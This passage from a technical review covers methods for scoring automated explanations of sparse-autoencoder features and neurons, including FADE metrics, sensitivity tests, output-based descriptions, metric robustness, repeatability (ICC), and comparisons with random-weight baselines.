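A score of 1 means the activations separate the two kinds of text completely, and 0 means they don't separate them at all. The absolute value allows for neurons that encode a concept with negative activations. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Text about belts doesn't activate the feature, so clarity is low.

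**Responsiveness** uses existing passages, some with very high activations and some with lower ones. A language model rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. The program discards the uncertain passages, rated 1, and applies the same formula to the rest. "Belt" scores well here because the passages that activate the feature contain the word.

**Purity** uses the same ratings but asks whether the strongest activations belong to the concept. The program goes down the passages in order of activation and computes the average precision, where r_j and p_j are the recall and precision at the j-th cut-off:

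purity = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) p_j

An invented example shows how responsiveness and purity differ. A feature fires most strongly on ten passages about tennis, less strongly on ten about tax, and not at all on 80 others. Its description is "tax". Each tax passage has a higher activation than 80 of the 90 passages on other subjects, so responsiveness is 0.78. But the tennis passages all rank above the tax passages, so purity is only 0.33. Low purity is therefore a useful sign that a unit is polysemantic or that its description is incomplete.

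**Faithfulness** is a steering test. The program multiplies the unit's activation by several factors while the model continues random passages, and a language model judges which continuations express the concept. R_max is the highest share of such continuations for any factor, and R_0 is the share when the activation is zero:

faithfulness = max(R_max − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0)

If 10% of continuations mention tax when the feature is off and 40% do at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.33. A unit that suppresses a concept gets no credit under this measure. Puri and colleagues also don't check that the steered text still makes sense, so text that just repeats a word might count as success.

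They used these measures on SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to compare ordinary descriptions with two word lists that needed no explainer. One list, TF-IDF, contains words that are common in a feature's 15 top excerpts but rare elsewhere. The other contains the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. MaxAct* is the team's own free-form method.

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
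|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words typical of the top excerpts (TF-IDF) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| MaxAct* | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The TF-IDF list scored about the same as Neuronpedia's sentences on clarity and higher on responsiveness, so a sentence isn't always better than a list of words. Another free-form method scored higher than both on all three input measures. The promoted tokens had the highest faithfulness, as expected, since they describe the output.

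Puri and colleagues also used FADE to evaluate the neuron explanations that Transluce selected by simulation score. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and their purity was lower. A high simulation score therefore didn't show that a neuron responded only to the concept in its explanation.

### When the feature is at fault

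If text written from an explanation fails to activate a feature, the explanation may be wrong, or the feature may activate on only some examples of the concept it seems to represent. SAE training can produce such gaps. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two causes by leaving out the explanation. Their method has four steps:

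1. **Collecting examples.** A program finds 15 short passages that activate the feature, ten of them from the top.
2. **Writing similar text.** GPT-4.1 mini reads these passages, without any description, and writes ten new ones like them.
3. **Running the text.** The program checks whether each new passage activates the feature.
4. **Scoring.** The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that do.

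One study tested an SAE with about a million features. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. A reader could easily understand the top excerpts of a feature with low sensitivity and still be wrong about when it fires.

The generated text doesn't seem to be the reason some passages failed to activate a feature. People compared 62 of these passages with ones that did activate it, and rated 79% of the 62 "indistinguishable". For real activating passages, the figure was 83%.

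The 6% may not hold for SAE features in general. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing when the program shortened their passages, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. They also found that average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs.

In preliminary experiments, adding automatically written descriptions to the generator's prompt produced passages that activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. So when a generation test fails, a researcher can repeat it with examples in place of the explanation. If the new text activates the feature, the explanation probably caused the failure.

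### Descriptions built from the output

Faithfulness is the only one of these tests that shows whether a description captures a feature's effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on top excerpts with two kinds based on the output.

In VocabProj, GPT-4o mini writes a description from the 50 tokens the feature most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses, as estimated from the weights. In TokenChange, it receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most when the feature was fixed at a high value. Both methods produce free text from statistics that a template could list directly.

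In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the program fixes the feature at each of four values, two positive and two negative, producing twelve short texts. The program does the same with two random features, and a judge, also GPT-4o mini, picks the set of texts that best matches the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed this test and the earlier input test, for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

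| Basis of the description | Gemma features, input | Gemma features, output | Llama neurons, input | Llama neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top excerpts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Top excerpts, best of many candidates (Transluce) | – | – | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three sources in one prompt | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
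| All three descriptions joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

For Llama's neurons, ordinary descriptions worked very well for generating activating text but were barely better than chance for identifying the neuron's effect. Choosing among many candidate descriptions by simulation score hardly helped. Ordinary descriptions did better for Gemma's features, but their 49.2% success rate includes lucky guesses. If the judge guessed at random whenever a description didn't help, only about 24% of the descriptions enabled it to identify the right texts. With all three sources in one prompt, the figure would be about 47%.

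Output-based descriptions weren't always better. For one set of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions from top excerpts passed the output test 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for VocabProj and 72.0% for TokenChange. The judge is also instructed to look for the literal words of the description, which suits methods that start from promoted tokens. But the judge seems competent, since it did better than three graduate students on a sample of 100 features.

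Input and output descriptions can differ even when both are right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared top-excerpt and VocabProj descriptions that had passed both tests, for 100 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear connection for 13%. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for the remaining 23%, the two described different parts of one role. A companion post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a feature of the last kind, which fires on words such as "Election" and "Inauguration" and promotes "day", "week" and "year". It probably helps produce phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day".

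Output methods also need little computation. To describe every neuron in Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj would need about 140 times less computation than using top excerpts from a modest sample of text, and TokenChange about 390 times less. Output methods also work for dead features, which never fired on the stored text and so have no excerpts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built up to 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features, using the output descriptions and the tokens behind them. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the model's main internal state, but only 9% of those in the outputs of individual layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token. Because each feature had so many attempts, these results show that the features can fire, but not that their descriptions are correct.

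### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues measure how much easier it is to guess the explanation after reading steered text. Their explainer sees ten prompts, each with the tokens that became more likely when the feature's activation was raised, and writes a short phrase such as "numbers". The model then continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once with steering and once without. A scorer reads each result and computes the probability of the explanation z as a description of what the passage has more of than usual:

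intervention score = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

If steering typically raises the probability of "numbers" from 0.01 to 0.05, the score is about 1.6. A score near zero means steering didn't make the explanation any more likely, either because the explanation is wrong or because the feature has no clear effect at that strength.

Steering strength needs careful control because a strong enough intervention can make a model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and those words are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the steered next-token probabilities diverge from the normal ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues control strength in the same way. When they doubled their limits, one feature about buying things produced little except "purchase purchase purchase".

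In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features had higher intervention scores than features of a random, untrained SAE, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Some features that look hard to explain may therefore need a different kind of explanation. For example, one feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

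### Checking a template

A program can run most of these tests on a templated explanation without a scorer. As with Gao and colleagues' token patterns, this takes little enough compute to do on large amounts of text, which will include the difficult cases without a special search.

| Slot | What a program can check | What still needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest tokens and the words before them | Precision and recall on new text | Whether an unlisted word belongs to the same category |
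| Firing rate | The rate on new text | Nothing |
| Promoted tokens | Scores from the weights, and logit changes under steering | Whether longer steered text has a common theme |
| Concept label or formula | Overlap with existing annotations | Whether the concept is present where nobody has annotated it |

Before running such a test, a researcher has to decide what the template predicts. "Strongest on: stop. Preceded by: don't (12), won't (8)" correctly summarizes twenty excerpts, whatever the feature does elsewhere. For new text, the researcher could predict that the feature is active only when both slots match, or whenever the first one does. In the earlier text with a hundred occurrences of "stop", the first rule would give precision and recall of 1, while the second would give precision of 0.1. The template doesn't specify which rule to use, so researchers should report the rule with the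 score.

A program can also generate test text. To find features that respond to a token regardless of context, EleutherAI placed each token that activated a feature among 19 random tokens and measured how often the feature still fired. Many features in the early layers of GPT-2 passed this test. If the program inserted only "stop", the "don't stop" feature would usually fail, which would show that the template needs its second slot.

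TokenChange's first step directly tests a list of promoted tokens. A program raises the feature's activation and checks whether the logits of the listed tokens rise, without GPT-4o mini having to describe them. A judge is needed only for a wider claim, such as that "her", "she" and "herself" show a feature for gendered pronouns. When a language model scores a word list, as in FADE, it may infer a category that the list doesn't state, so the score depends partly on the model's interpretation.

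## How far the scores can be trusted

Researchers use these scores to choose among candidate explanations and to compare whole SAEs. Both uses assume that a worse explanation gets a lower score and that repeating the test would give a similar result. For several common scores, one of these assumptions is false. A high average score also doesn't show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, because SAEs can score about as well on networks with random weights.

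### Damaging a correct explanation

Most scores compare two lists of numbers. One contains the unit's activation on each input, and the other records whether the explanation applies to that input. The second list can come from human annotators, from a simulator, or from the prompts behind generated text. Oikarinen and colleagues used this common form to compare 18 ways of scoring. They started with correct explanations and damaged the second list in two ways:

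- **Missing labels test:** A program removes each label with a probability of one half. The explanation becomes too narrow, as "dog" is for a neuron that fires on dogs and cats.
- **Extra labels test:** A program adds labels to random inputs that lack the concept, until there are about twice as many labels as before. The explanation becomes too broad, as "animal" is for the same neuron.

The score should fall in both tests, and to pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues used real neurons from vision and language models and simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

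Suppose a concept occurs in 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a neuron fires on exactly those ten. Removing five labels or adding ten wrong ones has these effects:

| Formula | Correct labels | Five labels removed | Ten wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
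| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes because the neuron is silent on 9,990 inputs, and even the damaged explanations are right about nearly all of them. AUC has the same problem with wrong labels. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this imbalance between silent and active inputs was the main reason metrics failed. When simulated neurons fired on more than 10% of inputs, only recall failed the extra labels test. SAE features fire far less often than that.

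Five formulas passed both tests: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity (which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first) and AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. For real neurons, correlation fell in more than 99% of cases in each test. Precision fell in only 46% of cases when labels were missing, and recall never fell when there were extra labels.

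Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on firing and silent inputs, fell for only 54% of real neurons in the extra labels test. Detection with equal numbers of activating and random passages is a form of balanced accuracy, which is why the overly broad explanation "the word stop" could be expected to get a nearly perfect detection score in the earlier example.

Correlation passed when the inputs were a representative sample, but it failed with the mixture of top and random inputs that simulation scoring uses. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. With this mixture, adding wrong labels lowered the score for 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% for the representative sample. In the example above, 25 random inputs would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the ten wrong labels. This supports the reason Huang and colleagues gave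 for the errors they found in their audit of high-scoring explanations.

Because random wrong labels may be unlike the mistakes an explainer makes, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They also argue that most real mistakes amount to missing or extra labels. For example, naming only one theme of a polysemantic neuron leaves labels out, while describing a neuron for flying birds as "birds" adds wrong ones.

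Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. As a further check, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose role they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, each of which represents one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with an explanation and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest. A perfect result is 1, and random scores would give nearly 0.

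| Score | Result on neurons with known roles |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation, top and random inputs | 0.34 |

Anthropic's two large SAE papers from 2023 and 2024 used the rank correlation in the last row. Precision did nearly as well as F1 here, probably because most wrong pairings named an unrelated class and few were slightly too narrow. Cosine similarity did well, but Oikarinen and colleagues have some reservations about it because it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

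### Running the same test again

A score can have a good formula and still give a different result each time. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They used SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with up to about 260 features in each experiment. They tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity measure while changing one thing at a time:

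- **Corpus:** the text came from the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the SAEs), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Draw:** the explainer received ten passages picked at random from a feature's hundred strongest, and the researchers repeated this five times.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the explanation.
- **Paraphrase:** Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times without changing its meaning.

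They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the differences between features with the changes in a single feature's score:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

Suppose features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and repeated scores for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so the ICC is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. Swapping the two standard deviations would give an ICC of 0.2. By convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor. An estimate can be slightly negative when scores for the same feature differ at least as much as scores for different features.

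The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

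Simulation scores hardly depended on the wording of an explanation, but a new draw made them almost useless for telling features apart. Detection scores were the most stable overall, though they also did badly with a new draw. Fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed.

Of the ten features with the highest simulation scores, about seven stayed in the top ten after a paraphrase for Pythia and about nine for Apertus. The top-ten lists from before and after a new draw shared less than one feature on average, which is no better than chance. Someone who used a single run to choose features for steering or closer study would probably choose different ones after another run.

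Changes in the explanations don't seem to be the main cause of the variation in scores. In all five draws, one Pythia feature received almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the passages used for testing. They also warn that comparing the wording of explanations can't reveal the problem, since the explanations stayed similar even when the scores varied.

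### What a low ICC does not prove

Some of the instability may come from the procedure. The average simulation score over all features in the five draws was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. The two models share no features, so the close match suggests that how the researchers made each draw raised or lowered all the scores together. The negative averages are also strange, because even useless explanations should average about zero.

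The ICC for draws counts these shared shifts as variation within a feature. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shifts would raise the ICC for simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still poor, so the shifts explain only part of the problem.

Van der Ben and colleagues' simulation test may also differ from OpenAI's. They describe it as predicting an activation for every token, but in their published prompt they request one number per passage. A correlation based on a few passages would vary much more than one based on hundreds of tokens. Their result therefore may not apply to scores such as Transluce's, which came from a simulator trained to predict activations token by token.

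An ICC can also be low because the features hardly differ. Average fuzzing scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.57 in every experiment, where 0.5 is chance, so there were few real differences to reproduce when scoring was repeated. Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76 for a larger model, although they measured accuracy rather than AUC. Fuzzing may be more repeatable where it works better.

The detection tests used only ten activating and ten silent passages per feature. Changing the scorer's answer on one passage moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features in the draw experiment. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages of each kind, which should make their scores less noisy.

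Changing the corpus raises a different problem, because a feature may really behave differently on different kinds of text. One Pythia feature received explanations about bacteria and disease on the three prose collections and about computer viruses on code, and its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. Another received explanations about products and services on the Pile and about disclosures or directives on Wikipedia, and its score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. The low score on Wikipedia could be right if the feature has no clear role there. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which van der Ben and colleagues consider too similar for specialised features to explain the difference.

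### Comparing SAEs by their scores

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE designs, which differ in how they keep most features inactive, and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the SAE design for only 2%. These figures come from the full table; the main text gives somewhat different ones, including 59% for the draw. The design accounted for at most 3% in all other cases except detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% and the corpus for 46%.

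The designs also ranked differently on different scores. On Pythia, a standard SAE averaged 0.76 on simulation and a "Matryoshka" SAE averaged 0.60, but the two scored almost the same on fuzzing. The differences were small to medium at most.

This is mainly a warning about comparing scores from different papers. If researchers test two SAEs on the same text with the same explainer, a shift that affects every score will largely cancel out, but it won't if one paper uses Wikipedia and another uses web text. Averaging over 250 features also reduces the effect of random errors in individual scores, but that doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which of two particular features has the better explanation.

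Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws before interpreting any difference, and reporting the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5. Averaging over draws should help. If errors in different draws are independent, the average of k draws has a reliability of:

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Ten draws would raise the reliability of detection on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.68. They would also require ten times as much scoring, which matters when there are millions of features.

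### Reliability and validity

The repeatability study tests whether repeated measurements agree (reliability), not whether a score measures what its users think it measures (validity). A score that counted the letters in an explanation would be perfectly reliable, but it would not measure whether the explanation was true.

Low reliability limits validity. In the standard theory of measurement, a score with reliability R can have a correlation of at most √R with the quality it is meant to measure. For a reliability of 0.18, the limit is about 0.42. High reliability raises this limit but does not ensure that the score is valid.

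The missing-labels and extra-labels tests check whether a score responds to explanations that are too narrow or too broad, which is one part of validity. But people also use high scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model uses. That claim is hard to check directly because, as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out, there is no list of a model's true concepts to compare with. An alternative is to score units that are unlikely to represent anything the model learned.

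### SAEs for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Untrained:** the model as it was before its first training step.
- **Randomised:** the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version also replaced the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input, and another kept them.
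- **Noise control:** the trained model with a new random embedding every time a token occurs, so that the input carries no information about the text.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained, untrained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, however, the untrained and randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, which is consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding that scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, or changing their size, did not alter the overall pattern.

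A network with random weights can have features that are easy to explain because its input is already structured. Suppose an input x is a combination of a few concepts out of many, so that x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the list z has not, so an SAE may still recover it. Real networks also apply non-linear functions, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks preserved this kind of structure and perhaps strengthened it. They did not establish which effect explains their main result. The noise control has no such structure to preserve, because the same word has a different embedding each time.

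Many features of the random models respond to a single token. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "trainers", and the excerpts that activate it most strongly mention tennis coaches, Asics shoes and medical training equipment. Its explanation mentions people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations. A template with the entry "Strongest on: trainers" would be more accurate and would show how simple the feature is.

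To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Let p_i be the share of the total activation in the feature's top excerpts that falls on token i. The entropy is:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy H is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it is spread equally over eight. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but in the random models it stayed low. Features of the random models also tended to score worse when their entropy was higher, whereas the trained model had some features with both high entropy and high scores. An average score does not distinguish these features from single-token ones.

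Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. A feature that fires on unrelated tokens also has high entropy, as the noise control's features did. But a program can calculate entropy from the stored statistics without a language model, so it could easily be added to a template as another slot.

### A true description of an unimportant unit

The result doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are wrong. If a feature fires whenever the word "small" occurs, "the word small" is a true explanation and should score highly, whether or not the network has learned anything. Fuzzing and detection test whether an explanation matches a unit's activations, not how those activations arose.

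Other researchers responded similarly. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but attributed them partly to the explanation and scoring pipeline. The reply's writer added that they were not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE's features are interesting. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They also acknowledge that a random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe this computation correctly.

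The pipeline could still score explanations too generously. Many of the explanations for the random models were vague, such as "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs" for a feature whose strongest activations were all on "tasks". Another feature fired on the letters "lat", but its explanation described common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts". Fuzzing compares marked tokens from one passage with wrongly marked tokens elsewhere, so it may not penalise such vagueness much. The overlap in scores is therefore probably due both to accurate descriptions of simple features and to lenient scoring of poor descriptions, but Heap and colleagues did not measure how much each contributes.

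### SAEs with random parts

The trained model can also stay the same while parts of the SAE are random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs of 73,728 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared a fully trained SAE with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature has a fixed random direction, and only the encoder, which decides when the feature fires, can learn.
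- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** each feature reads the model's internal state through fixed random weights. Training can change only the threshold for firing and the direction the feature adds.

GPT-4o mini explained 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE and used the explanations to classify 50 activating and 50 random non-activating passages. The abstract gives an average accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 for the restricted one, but the results section gives 0.88 for the restricted one. The restricted SAE is the soft-frozen version, so its directions were not completely random. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

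Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen direction is very unlikely to match a real concept, because two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space usually have a cosine similarity close to zero. The probability that a given concept has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting points is less than 10⁻³¹⁵.

However, a direction can be related to a concept without matching it that closely. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the typical 0.02 between random directions in this space, so the soft-frozen SAE could learn a good deal.

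The encoder matters even more here, because the interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires. In both frozen-decoder versions, the encoder was free to learn which text should activate each feature. The frozen encoder is the better control for explanations of what makes a feature fire, and it did much worse than the trained SAE. Explanations can therefore score well, at 0.87, when a feature's direction is restricted, but this result doesn't show that they score equally well when its activations are random.

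The frozen encoder still produced some features with convincing explanations. Korznikov and colleagues found apparently coherent themes among the highest-scoring features of the restricted SAEs, such as future events and deadlines, measurements, and kindness. Among tens of thousands of random combinations of a trained model's state, some will follow a recognisable theme by chance. A few striking examples are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned a good set of features.

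Korznikov and colleagues compared the SAEs on other tests as well:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variation in the model's state | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Classifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted results come from more than one version. Across several models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variation, 21 of 30 for classification, and 20 of 30 for changing facts, though the gaps were often small. Korznikov and colleagues ran the interpretability test only once per SAE, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 could be due to chance.

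They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". They suggest using the restricted SAEs as a baseline, since a new design that clearly outperforms them would be better evidence of real learning. Heap and colleagues make a similar recommendation for random networks. An average score of 0.90 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but only slightly above the 0.87 from an SAE whose directions had to stay near random starting points.

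## Unsupported and uncheckable claims in free text

A low score shows that an explanation fits its feature badly, but not what is wrong with it. To find out, Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a study posted in 2026, read individual explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library for explaining and scoring features. They wrote their own explanations of the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and judged Delphi's. They judged that 19 of the 50 failed, but only two of the 19 were plainly false.

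### Ways to be wrong

Free-text explanations can fail in several ways that require different tests to detect. The examples in the table come from Parkhamchuk and Payne's features and from the GPT-2 neurons that Huang and colleagues audited.

| Fault | Explanation | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The preposition "on" | The feature responds to nouns connected with television |
| Unsupported detail | Technology words, "specifically focusing on Linux and robots" | The neuron fired on "Raspberry Pi" but not on "Ubuntu", a version of Linux |
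| Scope too narrow | The phrase "so far" | The feature also fires on "thus far" and "to date" |
| Scope too broad | Reflexive pronouns | The neuron fired on "themselves" but not on "herself" |
| Input pattern for an output feature | A pattern in the text | The feature anticipates a next word related to applications |
| Vague wording | "mentions of pizza and related food items" | A reader can't tell whether pasta counts |

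False statements are the easiest to expose. A few sentences that contain "on" but have nothing to do with television would refute the first explanation in the table. The other false explanation was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in the letter u. Language models read tokens whole and often miss the letters inside them. One could also call "short substrings" too broad, so the line between false and overly broad explanations isn't sharp.

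An unsupported detail may still be true. GPT-4 saw only five excerpts for each GPT-2 neuron, so one or two mentions of Linux could have been enough for the explanation to mention it. Another neuron's explanation was "proper names, specifically names related to mathematicians, scientists, and artists", but the neuron fired on "Einstein" and not on "Stephen Hawking". A free-form explanation can also add a purpose, such as keeping an encouraging tone, which no number of excerpts could support.

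According to *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and sentences that narrowly fail to activate a feature expose this better than unrelated sentences do.

An explanation may accurately describe the input pattern for a feature that mainly affects the output. Detection will then give the explanation a good score, even though it leaves out the feature's effect on the output. Delphi doesn't use promoted tokens, so it describes every feature by its inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that this is the wrong kind of description for about 15% of the features they examined.

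### How often each fault occurred

To pass, an explanation had to account for most of the feature's activations, take no more than two short sentences, hold up against edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the 19 failures into four groups:

| Fault | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Wrong coverage | 7 |
| Output feature described by its inputs | 7 |
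| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One explanation in the last group took 89 words to list weekdays and time ranges. Parkhamchuk and Payne said in 14 words that the feature responds to temporal information in formal announcements of events.

Falsehood was the least common fault, though only by one explanation. With only 50 features, the true failure rate for this SAE could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, even if the features were a random sample. The rate also depends on the criteria. If explanations only had to describe the inputs, the seven output features would not count as failures, which leaves 12 failures, or 24%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also used their own explanations as the standard for judging Delphi's.

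They call the coverage failures "sensitivity" failures and cite Tian and colleagues as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. But Tian and colleagues found that most features did well, and they were measuring gaps in the features, not in the explanations.

### Why the experts' explanations scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne then asked whether careful people could do better. Interpretability researchers wrote explanations using Neuronpedia, where they could try their own prompts and steer the model. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for the 27 features that had an explanation from every source. The agent is a language model that could run similar tests.

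| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity in meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |

The experts had the best explanation for only one of the 27 features. Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary shows a slightly different gap because it compares the experts' 58% on detection with the other methods' averages over all three tests.

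One reading is that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, handles qualified statements badly. The experts' explanations contained more conditions because the experts tried to cover weak activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and look much messier than the top excerpts. For the "so far" feature, Delphi's short explanation scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation, that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

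That result is hard to explain by a fault in the experts' longer explanation, which covers everything that Delphi's does. If the feature was inactive in half of the test passages, about three-quarters of those inactive passages would have to contain "thus far" or "to date" for the longer explanation to score so much worse. Ordinary text contains these phrases far less often. The scorer probably misapplied the explanation, perhaps by accepting any passage that contained "so" or "to".

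Alternatively, some of the experts' text may have been hard for anyone to apply. One explanation, which referred to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate when they tested it by hand, but a person who knows what the writer meant by "nonstandard" has an advantage over the scorer. A reader without that knowledge might not do much better than the scorer did.

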